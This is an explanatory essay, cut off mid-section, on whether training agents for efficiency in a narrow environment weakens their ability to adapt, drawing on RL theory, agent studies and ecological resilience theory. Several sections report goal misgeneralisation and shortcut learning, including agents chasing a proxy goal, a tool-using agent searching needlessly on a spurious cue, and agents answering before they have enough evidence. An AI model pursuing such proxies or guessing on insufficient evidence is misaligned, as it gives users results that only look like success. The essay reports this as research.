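# Does training an agent for efficiency in a narrow environment make it less able to adapt to new ones?

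## What do efficiency, distribution shift and adaptation mean for a learned agent?

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired through training, rather than one someone wrote by hand. Programs that play video games, steer simulated cars or operate a web browser for a user can all be learned agents. Many learn by trial and error. The agent acts in a training environment, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever behaviour scored well. People then often use it in a different environment, such as when a robot moves from its simulator to a real kitchen, or a shopping agent meets a website its developers never saw. An old worry is that an agent can become very good, and very fast, in its training environment in ways that leave it worse equipped for anything different. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what "fast", "different" and "worse equipped"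 mean.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of this kind of trial-and-error learning, and Murphy (2024) sets out its standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state (a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead), and picks an action. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

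Discounting slightly reduces an agent's return when it takes longer to reach its goal. In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching its goal. Its discounted return is 0.86 if it gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. An agent that maximises discounted return therefore has an incentive to reach its goal quickly, even if nobody set out to reward speed.

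The same vocabulary applies to agents built on language models. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model is the policy, the state is the whole exchange so far, and an action is a stretch of written reasoning plus a command to the environment. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each run. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward runs more probable.

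Training usually covers a family of related situations. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a family with a parameter c, the context, which stays fixed within an episode and can differ between episodes. The context might be the level number of a game or the colour scheme of a simulated room. With discounting included, the training objective is

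$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,c}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The inner expectation averages over chance events within one context, and the outer one averages over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in training.

Contexts that never occur in training have zero weight in J_train, so two policies can have the same J_train and behave quite differently in a context outside the training distribution. For example, the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with machine-generated levels, trains an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and tests it on the full range. An agent that had memorised 200 routes could earn the same training score as one that had learned to play the game.

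### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. Kirk and colleagues sort shifts by the part of the environment that varies, and most of these can be illustrated with a self-driving car. Dusk changes only the road's appearance. A new city changes the layout. A different road surface changes the dynamics, meaning how the car responds to the same turn of the wheel. A new destination changes the goal, and with it the reward. The agent usually needs some indication of a new goal, so if a car drives to the old address because nobody entered the new one, that isn't evidence about its ability to adapt.

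Their formalism keeps the set of actions fixed, which is reasonable for a game controller. Language-model agents often act by writing the names of tools, and those names can change, so describing their shifts requires a further category, interface shift. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests this shift almost in isolation, using a layer between agent and environment that renames an action such as "search" to "find", lists the new name in the agent's instructions, and returns an error if the agent uses the old one. Goals, dynamics and rewards stay the same. The task is no harder, yet according to *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), agents fine-tuned on recorded runs can lose most of their success after a minimal renaming of actions.

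Some of that loss may come from an unfamiliar interface rather than lost competence. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the tool descriptions, argument formats and tool lists that a nine-billion-parameter model saw, and found that extra, distracting tools caused most of the drop in performance. They then added an outer layer that checks the model's tool calls and requests a correction when one fails. Without any retraining, this layer recovered 19 of 22 drift-induced failures on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another, which suggests that the model probably still had the underlying skill.

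Real shifts tend to change several things at once. When Xi and colleagues train an agent in a simulated web shop and test it in a simulated household, the relevant background knowledge, the observations and the available actions all change, so we cannot tell from the test score alone which change did the harm. Studies also define "new" differently. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat unseen tasks in a familiar environment as in-domain, and count a test as out-of-domain only when the environment is new. By their definition, moving from one shopping site to another is in-domain, while moving from shopping to mathematics is out-of-domain. Procgen's test levels are new levels of the same game, so a good result there is weak evidence about how an agent would handle a move from shopping to mathematics.

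### What "efficient" can mean

Task efficiency means reaching the goal of a known task with few steps, tokens (the units of text a language model writes) or other resources. Xi and colleagues give a clear example in BabyAI, a simple grid world in which an agent follows instructions. After reinforcement learning fine-tuning on the easier tasks, a three-billion-parameter model needed an average of 4.19 turns, down from 10.76, and wrote about 161 tokens per run, down from about 625. Their stated objective has no discount factor to favor earlier rewards. But training cut each BabyAI episode off at 10 turns, fewer than the model averaged before fine-tuning when the test allowed 20, so the cap may explain part of the reduction in turns.

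Efficient training means reaching a given skill in the training environment with little data or computing power. This is separate from whether the trained agent acts quickly and without wasted moves, and either kind of efficiency can occur without the other.

Then there is adaptation efficiency, how little experience an agent needs to become competent in an unfamiliar environment. This is close to what Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed as a definition of intelligence itself. In schematic form, each task contributes

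$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Priors are the relevant information the system holds before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives along the way. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the eventual solution that the simplest perfect training solution fails to supply. Because experience sits in the denominator, skill that took a mountain of practice counts for little.

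The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns the idea into a benchmark by counting the moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach ties general intelligence to a particular class of abstract puzzle and may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead. That seems a fair worry about the benchmarks, but it is a weaker objection to the definition, since one can count the experience an agent needs in any environment that is new to it.

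An agent's task efficiency can differ from its adaptation efficiency. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), persistent human players practised the released games until they reached the theoretical minimum number of moves. The organisers compared humans with machines on first runs only, because they wanted to measure learning rather than memorisation. On a first run, players use some moves to explore and find out the rules, and others to execute a solution. Practice removes the need to explore, so a perfect practised run doesn't show how many moves the same player would need in the next game, where they would have to explore again.

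Chollet also gives a reason why efficiency and adaptation might conflict. In one example, a learner must label points on a line after seeing that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The shortest program that is perfect in training leaves out everything that training did not require, and some of what it leaves out may be needed in a new situation. Chollet's other example is a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that maximises sweets and is not well prepared for much else.

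The argument is about the length of a program, though, which is different from the number of steps an agent takes when following it. A table of memorised chess openings takes many pages to write down but little time to follow. The example shows that stripping a policy down to what training requires can be a disadvantage later. Whether rewarding an agent for finishing in few steps strips down its policy in that way is an empirical question.

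### Ways of coping with change

Suppose a driving agent trained on dry roads meets ice. It may drive safely from the start because its habits happen to suit ice as well. This is zero-shot robustness, which means performing well in a new environment without first learning there. Or it may skid once, learn from it, and brake earlier for the rest of the trip. This is in-context adaptation, in which the agent's weights stay the same and what it learned is stored in its memory of the drive. For a language-model agent, that memory is the running transcript plus any notes it keeps. Finally, its engineers may collect a week of winter driving data and use it to update the weights, which is adaptation by further training.

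Usage varies. In the "zero-shot" setting of Kirk and colleagues, a policy gets no training in the test environment and no data from it beforehand, but a policy with a memory can still adjust within a single episode. The setting therefore covers both the safe first metre and the recovery after the skid. The distinction matters here because training could damage one and spare the other. Kirk and colleagues note that good zero-shot performance and good continual learning may trade off. They also point to a practical advantage of policies that never change after release. In high-stakes uses, somebody has to audit the policy, and every update to the weights would probably require a new audit.

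A single score measures zero-shot robustness, but measuring either kind of adaptation requires a curve of performance against experience. Adaptation efficiency is how little experience the agent needs to reach a useful level on that curve.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version of the claim that narrow training costs adaptability concerns the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

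where J_test is the same expected return taken over the new environments. On this version the gap widens as training goes on. To check it, one measures both terms at several points during training. A growing difference confirms the claim, and out-of-domain gains that keep pace with in-domain gains refute it.

The gap between an agent's scores in its training environment and a new one can widen even when both scores improve. When Xi and colleagues trained their smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score there rose from 15.3 to 87.9, and its score in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, rose from 13.2 to 23.1. The gap grew from about 2 points to about 65. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, so a small gap is a poor goal by itself. They also caution that the size of the gap may mean little when the two environments'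 rewards are not comparable, as is the case here, since WebShop gives partial credit and ALFWorld is all or nothing.

A stronger version of the claim is that out-of-domain performance falls in absolute terms. Xi and colleagues also report an instance of this, in which their larger model's WebShop score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Liu and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, scores fell in unseen environments while in-domain scores rose. An out-of-domain score that stays at or above its starting level throughout training would refute this version. The choice of baseline matters, because a score can fall from its peak and still end above where it began. The number of test environments matters too. The same BabyAI-trained model improved from 33.6 to 39.3 in TextCraft, a crafting game, so a study that tested only WebShop would have reached the opposite conclusion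 from one that tested only TextCraft.

The remaining version of the claim is that heavy training in one environment makes the agent slower to learn another. Testing this requires measuring how quickly the agent learns, which a single test score can't show. An experimenter would take copies of one agent after a little and after a lot of training in environment A, train them all in environment B by the same method, and count how much experience each needs to reach a fixed score. If the heavily trained copy needs more, that supports the claim; otherwise, the result counts against it. The fixed score should be one that every copy can reach, a condition Chollet sets for any comparison of learning efficiency. Reporting the starting score and the rate of improvement separately also helps, since a copy that starts lower in B will take longer even if it improves at the same rate. The same design measures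 in-context adaptation if the weights are frozen in B and experience is counted in moves or episodes.

If an agent keeps improving in its training environment while its performance elsewhere falls, the gap between the two widens. The gap can also widen without a fall, if performance elsewhere stays flat or improves more slowly. How fast the agent learns in a new environment is a separate matter, since it can start badly and recover within minutes, or start well and then barely improve. Attributing any of these effects to efficiency requires comparing two agents that succeed equally often in training but take different numbers of steps. Without that comparison, longer training or a narrower set of tasks could explain the result just as well.

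## Why might getting better at one environment make an agent worse in another?

Policies that earn the same reward in training can behave differently in new levels, as when one agent memorises 200 Procgen routes and another learns the game. They can also differ in parts of the training environment that the agent never visits. If a delivery robot never enters the east wing of a building, its behaviour there has no effect on its reward, so training does nothing to make that behaviour sensible. Which of these policies the agent learns depends on its network, its learning algorithm and partly on luck.

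This explains why a trained agent may behave arbitrarily in a new environment, but not why more training would make it do worse there. That would require optimisation to favour policies that do badly elsewhere over policies that would have worked. This could happen in several ways, each of which requires particular conditions.

### Too few levels to be sure

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so following the map scores higher there than peeking, and training will produce a robot that follows the map. In new zoos, the robot will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking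 would have worked better.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the problem is fully observed in the usual sense. But a robot that can't reliably read a new map is in much the same position as one that has no map. Ghosh and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the evidence from training, and let P(M | D) be the probability that the true environment is M given that evidence. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the expected return at test time is

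$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_{M}(\pi)\right]$$

In effect, each test episode begins with an environment drawn at random from all those that training hasn't ruled out, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. This is called an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here, the hidden part is whatever the agent failed to learn about its environment.

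A good policy for this problem has to allow for uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. It generally needs memory, so that the agent can identify the environment during the episode, and the best policy without memory may need to act partly at random. Standard algorithms optimize for the training levels as if no others existed. They tend to find a deterministic policy that needs no memory, because a fully observed environment always has an optimal policy of that kind.

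Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent guessed a picture's label until it was right or had made 20 guesses, losing a point for each wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, the agent either labelled a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and another ruled out each wrong label and tried the next most likely. Both matched the original agent in training and did better on new pictures.

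Suppose the evidence makes a picture 90% likely to be a shirt and 10% likely to be a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" loses 2 points on average, because one time in ten all 20 of its guesses are wrong. An agent that rules out "shirt" after one failure loses only 0.1 on average. For an agent without memory, the best policy is to pick each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood, which here means "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, for an average loss of about 0.6.

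When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best action may be one that isn't optimal in any of them. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always gives 0. An agent without memory should take the third action every time, but training it to perfection in either environment would teach it never to take that action.

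Ghosh and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm, to train agents on only 50 levels of a maze game. The agents' return on new levels fell during training and finished below that of the random policy they started with. The researchers' own method, which trained four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalised disagreement between them, avoided the decline. They acknowledge that this method only crudely approximates solving the epistemic POMDP, so its success supports the theory only indirectly.

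The argument applies when the training levels leave several environments possible and those environments require different behaviour. With enough zoos, the robot would learn to read any map. If one policy is best in every environment that remains possible, the agent can follow it without hedging. But being best in nearly all of them isn't enough, because an action with a reward of 1 in 99% of the possible environments and −200 in the rest has an average reward of about −1.

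### Cues that are cheaper to learn than causes

An agent can come to rely on something that merely accompanied reward in training. One game-playing agent always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level in training, and it learned to run right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of failure requires training varied enough for the agent to acquire real skills, and a proxy goal that is correlated with the true goal in training but not elsewhere. Even then, the agent might learn the true goal. They expect the proxy to be learned more easily if it uses simpler features or offers more frequent feedback. The proxy doesn't have to match the true goal perfectly in training. In one of their mazes, the agent kept using location as its guide even when the goal could appear anywhere in a small region near the corner.

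*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) considers a robot picking up an object that always appears against the same background texture. The robot may learn to respond to the texture if that is easier to learn than the object's shape and position, even when shape and position predict the right action better. If u is the real cause, v is the shortcut and a is the action, a robust policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), so changing the texture alone does not affect how the robot acts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the idea to robots that follow instructions. If each instruction always comes with the same visual cue, a robot can ignore the instruction and still succeed, and the failure appears only when an instruction is paired with a different cue.

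Language-model agents pick up shortcuts as well, and one experiment suggests they do so more as they become competent. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a web search tool and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. They added an irrelevant tag, such as a label resembling web-index metadata, to every factual question. After training, adding the tag to school maths problems raised the agent's rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a test that scored only final answers would not have detected the shortcut.

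Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting programming-related tags on the maths problems, and found almost no increase in needless Python calls on factual questions. The difference seems to come from what the agent had learned, since its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training while its maths accuracy stayed flat. When they put the programming tags on the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the effect is apparently large only if the tag also suggests the tool. The experiments compared only two tools, but the results are what one would expect if training strengthens a useful habit along with whatever happens to accompany it.

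In these examples the designers put the misleading cue into the environment, but an agent can also create one by settling into a routine. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour, losing 0.1 reward per step. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes one direct path after green and another after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember it. When the researchers added ice at test time that pushed the agent from one path onto the other, it went to the wrong goal.

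With PPO, the return in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agent committed to its paths. The agent had lost an ability it still needed, even though every path it took during testing was also possible in the original maze. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies that report policy confounding, but Suau and colleagues say that their own experiments in small grid worlds do not show how common it is in realistic settings.

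Their experiments do show when the decline happens. PPO learns from the current policy's own runs, so its training data narrows as the policy does. DQN learns from a store of past experience, and with 100,000 stored steps it performed perfectly in both versions of the maze long after it had converged. With only the last 10,000 steps stored, its performance in the icy maze declined, as PPO's had. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the icy maze, although random noise wasn't enough in another of their environments.

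### One route crowds out the others

Policies narrow because of a feedback loop in reinforcement learning. When a run scores well, training makes its actions more probable. The agent then tries them more often and reinforces them again, while it tries the alternatives less and has fewer chances to improve them. The usual measure of how spread out a policy is in state s is its entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

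which is zero when the agent always takes the same action. *What Broke & Why* (2026) followed a search agent whose entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

Some decline in entropy is a normal part of learning, since a good policy should stop trying bad actions. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies agents that carry out long research tasks, therefore counts a fall in entropy as collapse only when reward has also stopped improving. After such a collapse, further training achieved little, and the agents increasingly repeated a narrow set of research behaviours. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. Training a model to favour its preferred solutions even more strongly can make it more likely to succeed on a single try but less likely to succeed at least once in many tries. This matters for adaptation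 because an agent may well need many tries in an unfamiliar environment.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent to keep its options open. It maximises

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right]$$

where r is the reward and α, the temperature, sets how much entropy is worth. In a single choice, the best policy under this objective picks each option with probability proportional to exp(return/α).

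Suppose two routes have returns of 6 and 4. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the better route 88% of the time. Its expected return is 5.76, below the maximum of 6, but the entropy bonus adds 0.37, so the agent scores higher on the combined objective than one that always takes the better route. Now suppose the better route closes and the agent samples a route again at each attempt. The table shows how many attempts it needs, on average, to take the other route.

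| Temperature | Chance of taking the better route | Expected return in training | Average attempts after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic) | 100% | 6 | never takes the other route |
| 1 | 88% | 5.76 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 73% | 5.46 | 3.7 |

At a temperature of 2, the agent gives up about 9% of its training return and finds the open route more than twice as quickly as at a temperature of 1. The example assumes that the agent learns nothing from running into a closed road. An agent that remembered the closure and avoided it would take the other route by its second attempt at any temperature. With such a memory, even the deterministic agent would find the open route, and it gives up no training return. Randomness can substitute for memory here, as it did with the pictures of clothing, but it lowers the agent's return.

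Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this benefit. Let p be the dynamics of the training environment and let an adversary replace them with any p̃ from a set of similar dynamics. For a positive reward r,

$$\min_{\tilde p}\,J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\left(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r)\right)$$

The left side is the policy's score under the worst dynamics the adversary can choose, and the right side depends only on the training environment. Raising the right side therefore raises the policy's guaranteed minimum score under those dynamics. The adversary has a limited budget for changes, so it can make a few large ones or many small ones. If the set of actions is finite, the guarantee covers a budget at least as large as the policy's entropy, so more varied behaviour protects against bigger changes.

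In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and a barrier was then placed in the way. The policy from standard training almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often went round it. In another experiment, a robot inserted a peg into a hole. When the hole was moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and both policies failed with larger shifts.

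The guarantee has substantial limits. The reward r̄ on the right side is a pessimistic version of the real one, containing its logarithm and a term for how unpredictable the environment is, which may be hard to compute. The theorem doesn't guarantee robustness for the reward the agent trains on. The set of changes it covers also differs from the sets that robust control usually considers. Eysenbach and Levine also found that robustness required a fairly large temperature.

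A high temperature can itself do harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small example in which an agent chooses between two states. In the first, a specific tenth of the possible actions earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn -20. In the second, every action earns -1. An agent that can act precisely should choose the first, but maximum-entropy training chose the second because acting randomly there doesn't reduce the reward. In a simulated quadrotor with realistic dynamics, a maximum-entropy method likewise failed where PPO succeeded. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness without regard to what the agent is uncertain about can be arbitrarily worse than the policy that best hedges against that uncertainty. Ideally, a maze-solving agent would act decisively in familiar mazes and randomly only where it is lost.

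A narrow policy can also make an agent slower to adapt when it continues training in a changed environment. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), agents learned to avoid lava, which then became safe to cross and opened a shortcut. Agents found the shortcut with some exploration methods but never with others. The old route still worked, so the agents' reward did not indicate that anything had changed. This differs from loss of plasticity, in which the network itself becomes harder to train.

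### The price of looking

Suppose a robot can use one step to check whether a corridor is clear, and entering a blocked corridor wastes ten steps. Checking is worthwhile if the corridor is blocked more than one time in ten. In a training building where it is never blocked, every check wastes a step, so a per-step penalty or discounting of later rewards favors not checking. Without either, checking and not checking earn the same reward, and the robot may or may not keep the habit. In a new building where the corridor is blocked three times in ten, a robot that has lost the habit wastes an average of two more steps per trip than one that checks.

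If the training corridor were blocked one time in five, the same penalty would teach the robot to check for blockages. Rewarding speed removes information-gathering only when training contains so little uncertainty that gathering information takes more time than it saves. This loss of information-gathering is the most direct link between task efficiency and poor adaptation, because the agent becomes faster by dropping behaviour it will need later.

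Experiments on language-model agents show that training can harm information-gathering, although they don't isolate the effect of penalizing each step. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained a model to question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis, rewarding it for the outcome. Its score rose from 41.25 to 61.00, but it didn't get more new information per question. They then replaced the patient's answers with "Unknown". The untrained model lost 10.75 points and the trained one only 5.50, so training had made the model less dependent on what the patient told it. Their explanation is that a good question earns credit only if the model uses the answer. A model that is poor at using answers therefore gets little reward for asking good questions, and without good questions it gets little practice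 at using answers.

Rewarding speed can also reward guessing. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find a hidden object or solve a similar puzzle, and the reward for a correct answer shrank the later it came. A lucky guess earned the same reward as an answer backed by evidence at the same step. After training with this reward by two standard methods, the agents were less accurate on average than before. The smaller reward for later answers may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models were already answering too early before this training.

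Penalizing steps can even stop an agent from learning its training task. In a game called MysteryPath, the agent must find a hidden path and falls if it steps off. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best possible policy never incurs this penalty, yet success dropped to zero for every type of network. The agents stayed in known safe areas until the episode ended. Their actions were still quite random, so entropy was high, but they gained no new information. A bonus for visiting new states restored success to 55–60% for two of the networks. A matching penalty caused no collapse in another task, because the agents had nowhere to wait safely without a penalty. *RLVP* (2026) describes the same danger as an inaction trap, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to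 take none.

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on what it targets, and two studies penalised wasteful actions without penalising every observation. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two agents that were identical except that one received an extra penalty worth a fortieth of the reward for success. The penalised agent repeated observations less, covered more of the environment and later succeeded more often. Yang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducted 0.5 for those that weren't. This nearly eliminated needless searches and preserved accuracy.

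### Skills that carry over

Specialising does an agent no harm if the new environment requires the same behaviour that training rewards, and this is often true of at least part of what the agent learns. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents went to the wrong place in altered levels but still avoided obstacles competently on the way. In the tool-use experiment, training without misleading tags also improved accuracy on a separate set of factual questions, from about 29% to 51% in two of three comparisons and by less in the third.

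Information-gathering can be one of these general skills. Sin and colleagues developed a reward that favours taking further steps while the evidence still allows several answers, and answering once the evidence is sufficient. They trained three models with it and tested each on three benchmarks, two of which the models had never trained on. Accuracy improved in all nine cases. The share of episodes in which the agents answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8%, 0.4% and 36% on the three benchmarks to 51%, 12% and 74%. Given the same amount of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate than the original models, and their individual steps were about as informative. The improvement came from continuing to look until they had enough evidence, which is useful in any task where something important is hidden at the start.

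## What do theories of adaptive systems say about efficiency and resilience?

Ecologists, physicists and organisation theorists studied versions of this problem long before anyone trained an agent. Several concluded that tuning a system for steady output in familiar conditions makes it easier to break. Their theories rest on different assumptions, and a trained policy satisfies some of those assumptions much better than others.

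### Quick recovery and large shocks

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a more stable system returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is its ability to absorb disturbance and still keep the same relationships among its parts. Holling later called stability "engineering resilience", measured by the speed of return, and resilience "ecological resilience", measured by how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different regime.

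A simple equation can show both. Let x be a system's distance from equilibrium, and suppose

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,x\left(1-\frac{x^{2}}{b^{2}}\right)$$

After a small disturbance, the system returns at a rate of about k. After a disturbance larger than b, it moves away and never returns. So k measures engineering resilience and b measures ecological resilience. The equation lets k and b vary independently, so both can be large. The distinction therefore doesn't prove that there is a trade-off. Holling bases his argument for one on what happened when people managed ecosystems for constant output.

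Fishers in Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout had almost vanished. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, an invading predator. Lampreys were still rare, but fishers were probably already catching as many trout as the population could sustain, so a small increase in deaths was enough to make it collapse. By contrast, Holling argues that a forest in eastern Canada persists because it fluctuates wildly. Six outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir trees, have destroyed much of its mature fir since the early 1700s. The fir would otherwise have crowded out spruce and birch.

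Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, describes the mechanism most clearly for African grasslands. Wild herds grazed them in intense bursts, which favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the quiet periods in between favoured leafier grasses that grow faster. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, which gave the faster-growing grasses a permanent advantage. The land became more productive for a while, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn it into shrubland.

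The counterpart for a learned agent is training in which the situations that require a skill stop occurring. The maze agents of Suau and colleagues, for example, settled into two fixed paths and stopped remembering the signal they had seen. But the comparison is loose because grasses compete for the same ground and the losers die, while a neural network can keep an unused skill in its weights until a later update happens to damage it. An agent may therefore lose its equivalent of drought resistance slowly or not at all.

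Holling also looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which have flourished despite holding their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. He compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive, which was about 40°C wide for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded aquatic ones and 20°C for warm-blooded ones. He concluded that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience in whichever part of the system is regulated. A comparison of three broad groups is weak evidence for "inevitably". His observation that a steady internal temperature lets an animal stay active in both hot and cold weather seems more useful here, because it shows that the same regulation that reduces resilience inside the body can increase the animal's resilience to changes in its environment. Similarly, a robot whose balance controller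 tolerates very little deviation might cross more kinds of terrain than one with a looser controller.

### How much reserve is enough?

Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying Sustainability*, put efficiency and reserve on a single scale. Let T_ij be the flow of energy or material from part i of an ecosystem to part j. T_i· is everything that leaves i, T_·j is everything that enters j, and T is the total flow. They define

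$$A=\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\log\frac{T_{ij}\,T}{T_{i\cdot}\,T_{\cdot j}},\qquad C=-\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\log\frac{T_{ij}}{T},\qquad \Phi=C-A$$

The ascendency A is large when flows follow a few definite channels. The rest of the system's total capacity C is its reserve Φ, which comes from having parallel routes. The efficiency of the network is a = A/C.

Take four species with equal flows. If each passes everything to one other species in a loop, then a is 1 and there is no reserve, so losing any link breaks the loop. If each passes flow equally to all four (itself included), a is 0. If each feeds two of the four and each receives from two, a is 1/3. Ulanowicz and colleagues score a network's fitness with a function whose simplest form is

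$$F(a)=-e\,a\ln a$$

This is zero at both extremes and peaks at a = 1/e, or about 0.37. Adding an exponent to a moves the peak, and they chose the exponent that puts it at about 0.46, the middle of the range where they found real food webs. The interior optimum therefore describes ecosystems that have survived. It doesn't follow from any account of how networks fail, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a policy.

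A patrol robot that always visits the same rooms in the same order would have an a of 1, which makes it look brittle. It would get the same score even if it had an accurate map and knew three other ways round, because the formula counts only the routes in use. A food web's reserve consists of flows that are running now, but a learned agent can hold reserve that it never uses.

### Protection against the expected hazards

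Highly optimised tolerance is a theory of why well-designed systems can be both robust and fragile. Carlson and Doyle introduced it in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a toy model of a forest on a 32 by 32 grid. A spark lands at random, more often in some places than others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Planting to maximise the average number of surviving trees produces a dense forest, divided by firebreaks into small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. On average, more than 90% of the grid still holds trees after a spark. If sparks start to land evenly instead, the biggest patches burn most often. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire spread between patches, whereas small changes like this make no difference to the fires in a randomly planted forest.

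Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduced the idea to a problem of dividing up a resource. Hazard i occurs with probability p_i, and the loss it causes falls as its protection r_i grows. In a simple case the loss is 1/r_i and total protection is 1, so the designer solves

$$\min_{r}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i r_i=1$$

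At the best split, moving a little protection from one hazard to another changes nothing, which means that p_i/r_i² is the same for every hazard. Protection is then proportional to the square root of probability. (Doyle and Carlson subtract a constant from each loss, which leaves the best split unchanged.)

Suppose two hazards have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their square roots are 0.995 and 0.1, so the common hazard gets 91% of the protection and the rare one 9%. The table compares this design with an even split and with a compromise that is optimal if the designer thinks the two probabilities have a one-in-ten chance of swapping.

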